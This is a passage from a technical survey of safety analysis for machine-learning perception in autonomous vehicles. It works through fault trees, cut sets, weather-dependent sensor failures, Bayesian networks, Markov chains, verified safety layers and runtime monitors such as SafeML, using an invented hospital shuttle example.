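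Accuracy, safety and meeting the requirement have separate limits in this scheme. Suppose a car is 60 cm from the edge of its lane. Its network's estimate of that distance counts as accurate if it is within 5 cm and meets the written requirement if it is within 20 cm, but the car will leave its lane if the estimate is more than 10 cm too high. An estimate of 75 cm is therefore inaccurate and unsafe, yet it meets the requirement. The requirement is too loose, and an engineer who checks only for violations of it will miss this.

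| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues | The shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping network correctly locates lane markings, but they are old ones that no longer apply. | The detector correctly reports a man stepping into the path. The shuttle brakes hard, and a patient standing inside falls over. |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors that the developers failed to allow for make the lane edge seem farther away than it is, and the car drifts out. | The detector takes a life-size poster beside a bend for a person, as it sometimes did in validation. The shuttle brakes hard, and the patient falls over. |
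| Unexpected and accurate | A drone avoids an oncoming aircraft by banking left, which its training rewarded. The rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right. | During a fire alarm, people stream past the shuttle. The detector correctly reports all of them, so the shuttle stays put and blocks the fire engines. |
| Unexpected with error | A network misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background. | The detector misses a nurse in a cloud of steam from a laundry vent, and the steam also scatters the lidar's pulses. |

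The falling patient shows why the scheme goes beyond failure modes. No test of the detector would count its output as a mistake, and making it more accurate would not help. The remedy might be gentler braking at low speed or a rule that everyone sits down. The problem could therefore be seen as one with the braking, not the detector, but the scheme offers no way to decide because Smith and colleagues leave interactions between components out of scope. STPA, a method for finding unsafe control actions, is better suited to such questions.

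Whether an output is expected depends on what the developers know, so the same output can change category. Once the engineers know about the steam, they can include it in the training and test data, and another miss in steam would be an expected error. The two categories need different countermeasures. Developers can largely prevent expected contributions by covering the known conditions in the data, penalising dangerous errors during training, and testing against the safety limits. For unexpected ones, they have to rely more on monitors, fail-safe responses, and a second system that works differently, such as the lidar.

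Smith and colleagues intend the modes for use alongside FMEA. They support the modes with short examples rather than an analysis of a real system, and they say that the safety effects depend on the particular component, vehicle and surroundings.

### Fault trees with deficiencies

A fault tree can show combinations of failures that an FMEA table lists in separate rows, but a tree for a whole vehicle soon becomes unwieldy. Component fault trees deal with this by giving each component its own small tree. Each tree has input failure modes, which come from other components, and output failure modes, which the component passes on. Basic events represent failures that start inside the component, and gates connect these events and the input failure modes to the outputs. Joining the components' outputs to one another's inputs produces the tree for the whole system.

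Höfig, Joanni and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reliability and Safety*, compared these trees with classic ones in two industrial systems, a situation display and a redundant control system. They found that engineers could more easily see where to enter a change. Teams could also question one another about the interfaces between their components. For example, if the processing team realises that a wrong signal from another component would cause an error in its own, it can ask that component's team what might produce such a signal. However, although engineers can model a redundant component by copying the original's tree, the copy is misleading if a single cause can disable both components. The full tree generated for certification was also hard to read, though logically correct.

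When an umbrella hides a pedestrian from the shuttle's detector, nothing has broken, so the case does not fit the usual idea of a basic event. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* (Zeller, 2023) represents such cases with a separate element, the deficiency, in a component fault and deficiency tree. A deficiency combines a weakness of the component with the condition that triggers it. For the shuttle, the weakness would be poor detection of partly hidden people, and the condition would be the presence of an umbrella. The tree also has an element for measures, which are meant to stop a failure or a deficiency from spreading.

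To build the shuttle's fault tree, the engineer starts at the brakes and works back to the sensors. "Brakes do not engage" can result from a leak inside the brake unit or a missing stop command. The command is missing if the controller crashes, or if the detector and the lidar both report nothing. The detector reports nothing if no image arrives, its processor fails, or the umbrella deficiency is active. To counter the deficiency, the shuttle might keep a pedestrian in memory for half a second after the last bounding box.

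The engineer then looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the hazard. The brake leak is a minimal cut set by itself, but the umbrella deficiency causes the hazard only together with a lidar failure, such as mud on the sensor. In the tree for ghost braking, a poster that the detector mistakes for a person is enough, because either sensor alone can stop the shuttle. The engineer learns, without using any probabilities, that false alarms need their own countermeasure.

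Zeller's own case is a remote-controlled toy vehicle. According to *PANORover* (Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck, 2021), it detects obstacles and traffic signs and can brake or slow down against the driver's commands. In the 2023 version, a camera network detects pedestrians, ultrasonic sensors (infrared in the 2021 description) measure distances, and a sensor-fusion component combines the two. The hazards are a collision and an unintended stop. Zeller built separate fault-tree elements for the physical components, working back from the actuators to the sensors, and used the cut sets to look for missing countermeasures.

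He concluded that the method is feasible and that functional safety and performance insufficiencies fit in one model. The evidence is modest, since the method's inventor applied it to a toy vehicle. The new element may not be strictly necessary, because Zeller and colleagues had already said in 2021 that an ordinary component fault tree could represent insufficiencies. However, the new element does record whether each cause comes from something breaking or from a limit of the design, and these need different remedies.

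Zeller acknowledges several open problems. Sometimes it is better to model the weakness and its trigger separately. Fog that triggers weaknesses in several components could be such a case, though this example is not Zeller's. Different operating situations can produce different hazards, which adds top events and complicates the model. He also had no approach for quantifying deficiencies.

The connections in a fault tree can also be wrong. Analysts often rely on judgement to decide, for example, whether a missed detection gets through the fusion component to the brakes. In *Verification of Component Fault Trees using Error Effect Simulations*, Reiter, Zeller and colleagues (2021) propose simulating the effects of errors as a sanity check on these judgements. The simulation can expose a wrong connection between events in the tree, but analysts still have to think of the events.

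### The completeness objection

Engineers can work out from a brake valve's construction that it may stick open, stick closed or leak. They can't identify a pedestrian detector's weaknesses by inspecting its network in the same way, and there is no natural limit to the situations that might expose them. A fault tree that includes umbrellas, fog and low sun may still omit steam clouds, and nothing in the tree would reveal the omission. Critics can therefore say that a list of failure modes for a learned function gives false reassurance, because nobody can show that it is complete.

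The objection applies less to outputs than to causes. When a pedestrian is in the path, the detector either reports her or doesn't, and if it does, the report is either on time and in the right place or not. Engineers can cover every possible output because these categories are so broad, but the list of possible causes is endless. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has the same structure for AI systems in general. Its upper levels aim to be comprehensive, but the individual hazards at the bottom are not meant to be exhaustive, and assessors have to add to them. Even a complete list of wrong outputs would leave out correct outputs that contribute to a hazard, such as the report that made the patient fall.

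People who build these methods mostly accept the point. Smith and colleagues present their modes as a guide to systematic thinking, not an exhaustive list. Qi and colleagues do aim to cover all potential hazards, but they offer no test of whether an analysis has done so.

For a project on driverless regional trains in Germany, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, started from a list of known AI safety concerns. They recommend extending such lists for each application because the lists don't claim to be complete. Existing methods could supply evidence that the developers had dealt with many of the concerns, but the project could not show this for "unreliability in corner cases". That would have required a way to identify the rare situations within the train's operating conditions and a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar inputs on the line. Zeller and Schnitzer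 also doubt that the safety argument for SMIRK is complete, even though it is huge and covers only very restricted operating conditions.

One reply is that guide words make the search more systematic. A team that has to apply "no", "late" and "incapable" to every node will consider things that a free discussion would miss, though it still depends on its own imagination. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a way to test this. People responsible for a safety decision get 90 minutes, without automated help, to search an analysis for unrecorded objections, using words such as "partial", "deferred" and "assumed". In a separate exercise, they look for two or three serious errors planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are. A team that misses planted errors has probably missed others too. Finding them all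 is a good sign about the team, but it doesn't prove that the team has listed everything.

Engineers can also start from the environment instead of the component. ISO 21448 directs them to triggering conditions, which they can look for by asking which combinations of weather, light, clothing and road layout might expose a weakness. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) supplements the standard's model of cause and effect, partly because the standard recommends analysing the architecture for insufficiencies without giving a concrete method. A supplier that delivers a component for someone else's vehicle has to pass on the known triggering conditions. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes how a supplier documents them together with assumptions about how the customer will use the component. Its example is a trajectory planner that does not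 learn, but the shuttle's builders would want the same document from whoever trained the detector.

Accident reports can supply conditions that nobody imagined. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) collects failure modes from such reports. It notes that this method finds failures only after they have happened, and that public reports don't allow analysts to examine the components involved.

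A third reply is to give unknown causes their own event. The engineer adds "detector misses a pedestrian for a reason not listed here" next to the umbrella, the fog and the low sun. The unexpected modes of Smith and colleagues allow for such an event. It has no causes below it, so she can't remove it at the source and has to look for countermeasures that would work whatever the cause. The lidar would work unless the same cause blinds it too, as the steam does. She therefore needs another unknown event above the AND gate, for anything that defeats both sensors at once. That event is a minimal cut set by itself. Whether the hospital can accept it depends on how rare it is, which a tree without probabilities can't show.

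## From error rates to the probability of a hazard

To calculate how likely a hazard is, an engineer assigns a probability to each event at the bottom of the fault tree, then combines these up the tree with simple arithmetic. The arithmetic assumes that the events are independent, but a camera and a lidar on the same shuttle can both fail in the same bad weather.

### Gates and cut sets

Take two independent events with probabilities p and q. The gates combine them as follows:

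*AND gate: p × q*

*OR gate: p + q − p × q*

The subtraction in the second line avoids double-counting the cases in which both events occur. When the probabilities are small, this correction is tiny, and engineers often leave it out.

A large tree has many gates, so it is easier to work with its minimal cut sets. The engineer multiplies the probabilities within each set and adds the products. The sum can only be too high, since it double-counts occasions when two sets occur together.

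Suppose that the shuttle's camera misses 8.5% of the pedestrians who enter its path, for so long that braking comes too late, and that the lidar misses 2.9%. These figures, like all those for the shuttle, are invented, and no operator would accept misses this frequent. The hazard "no braking for a pedestrian" then has three minimal cut sets:

| Minimal cut set | Probability per pedestrian |
|---|---|
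| Brake unit leaks | 0.001% |
| Controller crashes | 0.002% |
| Camera misses her and lidar misses her | 8.5% × 2.9% = 0.247% |

The total is 0.25%, and nearly all of it comes from the last row. Halving either sensor's misses would roughly halve the total, while perfect brakes would hardly change it.

Cut sets also prevent the mistake of counting one shared failure as two independent failures, which can happen when probabilities are multiplied gate by gate. If the camera and the lidar share a power supply that fails in 1 in 10,000 cases, "power fails" appears in both branches below the AND gate. Multiplying the branches would give a probability of 1 in 100 million that both sensors lose power. The correct probability is 1 in 10,000, because a single power failure disables both sensors and is therefore a minimal cut set by itself.

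### An underwater vehicle, from HAZOP to error rate

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) attempted every step from a hazard analysis to the error rate of one network. Their example is the same kind of underwater robot that Qi and colleagues used for their layered HAZOP. In a simulator, the robot follows a series of waypoints, inspects assets such as pipelines and power cables, and then docks without help. A YOLOv3 network recognises six kinds of object in its camera images, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage.

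The analysis begins with what the people involved want from a mission. The robot should inspect every required asset, hit nothing, keep a minimum distance from each asset and dock safely. A HAZOP then looks for deviations. In one row, the team applies "wrong value" to the data flowing from object detection to obstacle avoidance and path planning. The cause is a misclassification, and the consequences are erratic navigation, an unsafe distance to an asset, a collision or a failed inspection.

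Such a row can't go straight into a fault tree, because one deviation may have several causes and several consequences. So Dong and colleagues write out event chains, each leading from one cause through intermediate events to one consequence. Their example starts with a misclassified asset and leads through three intermediate events to the loss of the safe distance. The chain becomes one path in the fault tree for that hazard, and the analysts choose gates to connect it with the other paths.

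The engineer can work up the finished tree, calculating the hazard's probability from those of the basic events. She can also work down it, starting with a tolerable probability for the hazard and trying different ways of dividing it among the basic events until she finds one the developers can achieve. Pai worked down the tree to calculate the recall his taxiing aid needed.

In an invented example, the robot's operator tolerates one loss of safe distance in 10,000 approaches and reserves half of that for causes other than misclassification. This leaves 0.005% of approaches for losses caused by misclassification. A sonar check catches 99 of every 100 misclassifications before the robot comes too close, so the network can misclassify up to 0.5% of the assets the robot approaches (0.005% ÷ 0.01). If its error rate is higher, the developers can retrain it or improve the sonar check.

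Someone still has to choose the figure at the top. Dong and colleagues list four principles that regulators already use:

- In the UK, the remaining risk has to be as low as reasonably practicable, given the cost and effort of reducing it further.
- French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.
- The US Food and Drug Administration asks for new medical devices to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market.
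- Under "minimum endogenous mortality", a new system must not add significantly to the risk of the population group with the lowest natural death rate.

Dong and colleagues propose comparing the robot's performance with that of the human divers and remote operators who do the job now. They urge the industry to start collecting records of how divers and operators perform, because these are lacking. They do not set a tolerable misclassification rate.

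### Estimating the network's rate

Dong and colleagues put more work into the other end of the calculation. They want the probability λ that the network misclassifies the next image it meets in operation. They divide the possible images into small regions and calculate:

*λ = Op₁ × λ₁ + Op₂ × λ₂ + … + Opₘ × λₘ*

Here Opᵢ is the chance that the next image falls in region i, and λᵢ is the share of images in that region that the network gets wrong. An error on a common kind of image therefore counts for more than an error on a rare one. Each λᵢ is found by taking many slight variations of an image and counting how often the network gets them wrong.

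They first tried this on an artificial problem with two classes of points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The classifier had an error of 1.8% on an ordinary test set. The new method estimated λ at 0.489%, with an upper confidence bound of 0.490%. Averaging over the cells without weighting them for use gave only 0.298%, because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where most points in this problem also fall.

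Real images have far too many possible regions for this. Dong and colleagues instead compress the images with a second network, estimate in compressed form how common each kind is, and test a random sample of regions. They compared normal training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the model:

| Classifier | Error on test images | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, normal training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
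| Handwritten digits, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Small colour photographs, normal training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Small colour photographs, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

For the photographs, the two measures rank the classifiers in opposite orders. The normally trained classifier does better on the test images but much worse on slight variations of them. Which classifier an engineer should prefer depends on whether a camera in use produces variations like those in the sample.

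The results for the robot are less definite because Dong and colleagues plot its estimated rate against the number of sampled regions but state no final figure in the text. Adversarial training lowered the rate, but it also lowered the network's average precision (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) on test images from 0.92 to 0.85. On a real wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs, the same training cut average precision from 0.99 to 0.80. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss of that size can make the classifier less reliable overall.

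The estimates rest on seven stated assumptions:

| Assumption | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| Images of different classes are always some minimum distance apart, and the existing data suffice to estimate it. | New data may contain two classes that lie closer together. |
| The dataset reflects what the network will meet in use. | Developers usually collect similar amounts of every class, however rare it is in use. |
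| All images in one small region show the same class. | If the estimated distance is too large, a boundary can run through a region. |
| In every region, the network does better than random guessing. | In some regions, it may be wrong nearly every time. |
| All images within a region are equally likely. | Changes in light and other natural conditions follow their own patterns. |
| The estimates for the regions are independent. | Dong and colleagues call this hard to justify in practice and adopt it mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. |
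| With a sample of regions, the choice of sample is the main source of uncertainty. | Errors in estimating Opᵢ and λᵢ may also matter. |

The fourth assumption is the most worrying for safety. Many regions contain no labelled image, so Dong and colleagues assume that the network's majority answer there is correct. If the shuttle's detector classified nearly every pedestrian under an umbrella as "background", the method would treat that answer as correct and record almost no errors in the region. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest looking for such regions or paying people to label more images.

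The method also covers only classification. It leaves out whether the network locates an object correctly, reports it in time and keeps track of it. The robot can also get too close to a pipe if the network classifies the pipe correctly but puts it in the wrong place. Dong and colleagues show how the steps connect, but the case can't show that the robot is safe enough because it gives neither a tolerable rate nor a rate for the robot.

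### Two sensors in the same fog

The invented calculation also assumes that the sonar check works as well when the network fails as it does at other times. Otherwise, the check may not catch 99% of misclassifications. If silt in the water disturbed both the sonar and the network, the network would need a much lower error rate than 0.5%.

The same problem affects the shuttle. Its average miss rates of 8.5% and 2.9% come from a site where 90% of pedestrians appear in clear weather and 10% in fog:

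| Weather | Share of pedestrians | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Fog | 10% | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Average | | 8.5% | 2.9% | 0.845% |

Within each kind of weather, the misses are independent by assumption, so multiplying the two sensors' miss rates is correct. Weighting the two products by how often each kind of weather occurs gives a joint rate of 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 8%, or 0.845%. This true rate is 3.4 times the 0.247% that the cut-set calculation gave by multiplying the averages. Among 100,000 pedestrians, both sensors fail in 845 cases, compared with 247 under the cut-set calculation.

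The difference has a simple formula. With fog present for a share f of pedestrians,

*both miss = (camera average × lidar average) + f × (1 − f) × (rise in camera misses in fog) × (rise in lidar misses in fog)*

For the shuttle, the second term is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.35 × 0.19, or about 0.6%. It is zero if fog affects only one of the sensors, and negative if one sensor does better in the conditions where the other does worse. When it is negative, the pair is safer than you would calculate from the averages alone, which is a good reason to combine sensors with different weaknesses.

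An engineer who knows only the averages may also choose the wrong improvement. Suppose the developers can afford one of two projects, halving the camera's misses in clear weather or halving them in fog. The hospital could also keep the shuttle parked when it is foggy:

| Change | Camera misses on average | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 0.845% |
| Halve the camera's misses in clear weather | 6.25% | 0.823% |
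| Halve the camera's misses in fog | 6.5% | 0.445% |
| Do not drive in fog | 5% | 0.05% |

The clear-weather project cuts the camera's average misses by 26%, slightly more than the fog project's 24%. But it cuts joint misses by less than 3%, while the fog project cuts them by 47%. Parking the shuttle cuts the joint rate about 17-fold without any change to the detector. An engineer could not work out these effects on joint misses from average recall, however precisely it was measured. Recall reported separately for fog would help, but the engineer would still need the lidar's figures and the AND gate to see how much fog matters.

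The invented figures only illustrate how the effect works. Its size on a real vehicle depends on the miss rate in each condition, and measuring those rates takes a great deal of data.

### Putting the weather into the model

The most direct remedy, shown in the table, is to calculate the hazard separately for each condition and weight the results by how common the conditions are. A fault tree can do this if it includes "fog present" as a separate event. One cut set is then fog, a camera miss in fog and a lidar miss in fog, with a probability of 10% × 40% × 20%, or 0.8%.

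The category "fog" may still be too coarse. Suppose half of the fog is thin and half is thick. The camera misses 20% of pedestrians in thin fog and 60% in thick, and the lidar misses 5% and 35%. The average miss rates in fog remain 40% and 20%, but the joint rate in fog rises from 8% to 11%, and the overall joint rate rises from 0.845% to 1.145%. The engineer can miss dependence in this way if she merges different conditions or overlooks one, such as the steam from the laundry.

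A fault tree soon becomes hard to read when it has to cover combinations of several conditions and sensors, and a Bayesian network handles these better. In *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Dai (2025) gives three reasons for converting fault trees into Bayesian networks: the events in an ordinary tree either happen or don't, the tree is static, and it can't represent probabilistic dependence between events. The last criticism is slightly too strong, because the "fog present" workaround can represent some dependence, but it quickly gets clumsy.

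Each event in the tree becomes a variable in the network, and each gate becomes a table of conditional probabilities. The table for an AND gate contains a 1 where all the inputs have occurred, the table for an OR gate contains a 1 where at least one has, and all other entries are 0. For the shuttle, the engineer then adds what the tree lacked by drawing arrows from "fog" to "camera misses" and "lidar misses" and entering the four miss rates. She can also replace a 1 or a 0 with a probability in between, for example if a passer-by sometimes presses the emergency stop when both sensors have failed.

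The network also lets an analyst reason backwards from observed failures. If the camera has missed a pedestrian, the probability of fog rises from 10% to 47%, and the probability that the lidar misses the pedestrian too rises from 2.9% to 9.9%. If both sensors have missed the pedestrian, the probability of fog is 95%. An investigator can use these figures after an incident, and a vehicle can use them while it is driving.

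Dai applied the method to two cases. In the first, a vehicle collision, perception failures contributed most to the risk, at 46.06 failures per billion hours of operation (FIT). In the second, a failure to detect an object, the probability of adverse weather given a failure was 45.76%, and the probability of occlusion was 58.72%. These add up to more than 100% because both conditions can be present in the same failure. Dai concludes that weather and occlusion are the biggest contributors.

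Figures like these need to be compared with the probabilities before the failure. If it rained 45% of the time anyway, a figure of 45.76% would suggest that rain had almost nothing to do with the failures. The shuttle's 47% points to fog only because fog is otherwise present for 10% of pedestrians.

### Confusion matrices and Markov chains

A vehicle acts on a stream of outputs, and each action changes its next camera image. Fault trees and ordinary Bayesian networks don't represent this feedback because they treat each encounter as a single event. A Markov chain can represent it with a list of states, such as positions on a taxiway, and the probabilities of moving from each state to each of the others in one time step.

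The analysis takes the detector's error rates from its confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true state and a column for each answer the detector can give. Each cell contains the number of test images with that true state and answer. Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) does this for Taxinet, a network that estimates how far an aircraft has strayed from the centreline and which way it is pointing. The paper builds one matrix for each quantity from 11,108 test images. The method involves running the network but doesn't require access to its internals or a model of the camera.

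A small invented case shows how the pieces fit together. An aircraft is left of the centreline. In this position, the network reads "left" 90% of the time, "centre" 8% of the time and "right" 2% of the time. After "left", the controller steers back to the centre. After "centre", it carries straight on, so the aircraft stays where it is and the network gets another try. After "right", the controller steers further left and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Let x be the probability that it leaves the taxiway before it gets back to the centre. Then:

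*x = 0.02 + 0.08 × x, so x = 0.02 ÷ 0.92 = 2.2%*

Now take another network that reads "centre" 2% of the time and "right" 8% of the time. It has the same 90% accuracy as the first, but x is now 0.08 ÷ 0.98, or 8.2%, nearly four times as high. This is because the controller's response to a wrong "centre" reading causes only a short delay, while its response to a wrong "right" reading causes an accident.

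Using a single matrix made from images in all weathers would repeat the mistake of multiplying the shuttle's averages. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) avoids this by using a separate probabilistic model of perception for each environmental condition. It combines each one with models of the controller and the vehicle's movement to form a Markov chain of the whole system.

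Several groups study how a detector's scores relate to the behaviour of the vehicle. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) cites two further examples. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray study metrics for object detectors that can be used in quantitative safety analysis of a whole system. Calinescu and colleagues instead generate controllers for systems with learned perception in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2024).

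Even a separate matrix for each condition records only how often the detector errs in a given state, not whether its errors come in runs. The shuttle has half a second, or five images, to start braking. If the detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of images independently, it misses her five times in a row once in 100,000 encounters. But if each miss raises the probability of missing her in the next image to 70%, because she is still holding the same umbrella, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.7⁴, or 2.4%. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases. To capture the difference, the engineer has to add "missed the pedestrian in the last image" to the states of the chain and estimate the probabilities from video rather than separate photographs. Pai's calculation for the taxiing aid would need the same correction if the aid's errors came in runs.

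### Errors that pass from one module to the next

Errors can be dependent because a condition such as fog affects two sensors at once, or because one module works with the faulty output of another. In *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of error in a sequence of modules. A primary error comes from the module itself, as when a detector overlooks a car in a good image. A propagated error comes from bad input, as when a noisy image makes the detector overlook the car and give the next module a wrong map of the road. They point out that a model that ignores propagation may underestimate the risk of system failure.

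The distinction also matters for the remedy. Suppose that 2% of the shuttle's images are blurred, and that the detector misses 3% of pedestrians in sharp images and 50% in blurred ones, or 3.9% overall. About a quarter of the misses come from the blurred images, and a heater that keeps the lens clear might be cheaper than retraining the detector. An engineer who sees only the overall rate may choose retraining instead.

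In practice, nobody labels errors as primary or propagated. Propagation is also a matter of chance, since a bad image makes a missed detection more likely but not certain. Existing datasets are of little help because they don't connect an error in one module with an error in the next. Some cover single modules, such as recorded camera images and laser scans, and others cover whole vehicles, such as California's reports of test drives in which the automated system disengaged.

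Pan and colleagues therefore create errors in a driving simulator. They intercept messages between modules and add noise to an image or delete some of the lidar points, at a time and with a probability they choose, then record the errors that follow downstream. Their statistical model splits each module's error rate into a primary part and a propagated part, and an algorithm estimates both, along with the probable type of each error. They report that this approach predicts errors accurately for a vehicle's perception system and takes less computation than the standard method. The results carry over to the road only if the injected errors resemble real ones, and Pan and colleagues mention continuing doubts about how realistic simulators are.

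### Does an independent safety layer make all this unnecessary?

One objection to modelling ML failures explicitly is that they are hard to quantify, and engineers could instead put a simple safety layer next to the ML component that uses no learning and that they can verify. On this view, the layer would stop the vehicle before every collision, however often the detector failed, so nobody would need to know the detector's error rate.

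Engineers have built systems like this. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a geometric algorithm searches the lidar data for obstacles. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect any obstacle whose height is at least k × distance + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If, for example, k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, the shuttle would be certain to detect an obstacle half a metre high from 30 metres away, but a person lying on the ground, 30 centimetres high, only from 10 metres. Engineers can use this guarantee to work out the speed below which the vehicle can always stop in time. If the learned system misses an obstacle, the safety layer overrides it and brakes.

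Bansal and colleagues tested the idea in a simulator. They replayed a learned driving system's actions from an empty road, so that it drove as if it had not detected a parked obstacle. With the obstacle in its lane, the unprotected system crashed in all ten runs, and Perception Simplex prevented every crash. When they moved the obstacle to the next lane, Perception Simplex completed only one run in ten, because it can't recognise lanes and braked for things that were not in the way.

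They improved the safety layer by letting it use the lane boundaries that the learned system has found. It now eases off the throttle for an obstacle in the next lane instead of making an emergency stop. With this change, the vehicle completed seven runs in ten, still without a crash. But the safety layer now relies on an ML output, which safety standards normally forbid.

To find out when this is acceptable, Bansal and colleagues draw a graph of all the modules, with an arrow wherever a fault in one can cause a fault in another. They give each arrow the probability that the fault passes along it. Lane detection and obstacle detection are independent in the sense that no path of arrows connects them. Bansal and colleagues prove that the safety layer can use the lanes and still guarantee that a failure in obstacle detection can't cause a crash as long as lane detection works.

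The proof fails for a module upstream of the obstacle detector, for example one that cleans the sensor data before the detector receives them. If the safety layer uses the same cleaned data, a single fault can cause errors in both. Suppose the fault reaches the safety layer with a probability of 40%, and a missed obstacle reaches the planner with a probability of 50%. If the upstream module and the obstacle detector are both faulty, the chance of a dangerous plan is 20%, compared with zero when the safety layer used its own data. The vehicle still has two layers under an AND gate, but their failures can now have a common cause. Bansal and colleagues therefore rule out sharing data in this way.

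Even the permitted kind has a price when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault reaches the planner, f₂ the same for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. The probability of a faulty plan is then:

| Design | Formula | With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.5, f₃ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety layer without shared lanes | f₁ | 20% |
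| Safety layer with shared lanes | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 36% |
| No safety layer | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 60% |

The figures in the last column are invented, but the order of the three designs never reverses. Bansal and colleagues accept the middle row because neither design's guarantee covers a double fault, and because safe driving requires working lane detection anyway.

Lane detection and obstacle detection are independent in the graph, but they read the same sensors, so fog or a dirty lens can degrade both at once and make the double fault more likely. The analysis excludes such cases by assuming that all sensors supply correct and timely measurements, and the driving simulations took place in clear daylight. To estimate how often the vehicle leaves the guaranteed region, an engineer has to model the errors of both functions, with the weather as a common cause.

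The guarantee is also narrow. It covers stationary obstacles and extends to those moving away. It concerns only whether something is there, not what it is, so it does not cover a misread speed limit sign. It also does not cover the harm that unnecessary braking can do to a standing passenger.

The objection is sound within those limits. If a verified layer is certain to stop the vehicle, the engineer can leave the detector's miss rate, one of the hardest numbers to obtain, out of the calculation for that hazard. But she needs a model of ML faults to find the limits, and Bansal and colleagues' proof is such a model.

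The limits largely determine the shuttle's joint miss rate. If someone proved that its lidar never misses a pedestrian in clear weather, the rate would fall only from 0.845% to 0.8%, because almost all the double misses happen in fog. If the hospital also parked the shuttle whenever fog came in, the rate would fall to zero.

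## Updating the risk estimate while the system runs

Parking the shuttle in fog removes nearly all of its joint misses, but only if something on board detects the fog in time. An average probability calculated during design can't do that, so engineers can put the safety model on the vehicle, feed it current sensor readings and recalculate the risk during the drive.

*ReSonAte* (2021) describes a framework that updates its estimate of the remaining risk from each hazard during operation. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the matching claim in the safety case no longer holds and the system switches to a contingency plan. In the framework's two examples, a car stops and an underwater robot surfaces.

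Failures of the ML component are hard to include in a running risk estimate because they are hard to detect. A brake controller can report low pressure, but when a sign recogniser misreads a sign, its output looks like any other. Its confidence score is not a reliable warning either. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) points out that classifiers can be wrong at 100% confidence. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) tried to address this problem for a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a human-driven one at short distances. They represented ML failure explicitly in a Bayesian network that runs while the vehicles drive.

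### Certificates with conditions

Earlier run-time methods for platoons mostly used true-or-false conditions. Schneider and Trapp introduced conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, in 2013. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) lists them among several attempts to move part of safety assurance from development into operation. A ConSert contains several guarantees, each with its own demands, and the vehicle checks on the road which demands it meets.

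For example, a hypothetical certificate for one vehicle in a platoon might guarantee safe following at 10 metres if the lidar and the radio link to the leader both work, and at 30 metres if only the lidar works. If the lidar fails, the certificate guarantees nothing and the vehicle has to leave the platoon. Experts check every variant in advance. The conditions can also include run-time evidence, which, according to *WAP* (2021), can come from any analysis that returns a yes or a no.

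A ConSert describes what a system can safely do at the moment. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) adds a separate assessment of what the situation requires, since a 10-metre gap might be enough on a dry road but too short on ice.

Müller and Liggesmeyer applied a related idea, dynamic safety contracts, to platoons. Arshadizadeh and colleagues object that both methods rely on binary conditions, which may not capture the uncertainty of real traffic. Kabir and colleagues had already used a Bayesian network for a platoon, but with a fixed speed limit and no sign recognition. Gautam and colleagues then added a sign recogniser that outputs its own uncertainty. Arshadizadeh and colleagues used a monitor called SafeML so that the network would allow for an unreliable recogniser and for inputs unlike the recogniser's training data.

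### How SafeML developed

A vehicle on the road can't count its classifier's errors because nobody labels the images, but it can compare the images with the training data. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) presents a monitor based on this comparison. During training, the monitor stores the statistical distribution of the data for each class. During operation, it collects a buffer of inputs and measures how far their distribution is from the stored one. The system accepts the classifier's answers if the distance is small, and switches to an alternative or calls a person if it is large. The method needs no access to the classifier's internals, so it works with any classifier.

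In *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues (2021) adapted SafeML to images, using a buffer of 15 images and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which contains photographs of 43 kinds of sign. Their classifier was right on 97.97% of the test images and recognised 435 of the 450 signs with a 60 km/h limit. They added a significance test because distances without one had failed to track changes in accuracy. For five important kinds of sign, they compared several estimates of the classifier's accuracy with the true figure. The Wasserstein distance gave the closest estimate for all but two. They warn that a buffer may react too slowly to a sudden change, and that a driver may not have time to take over.

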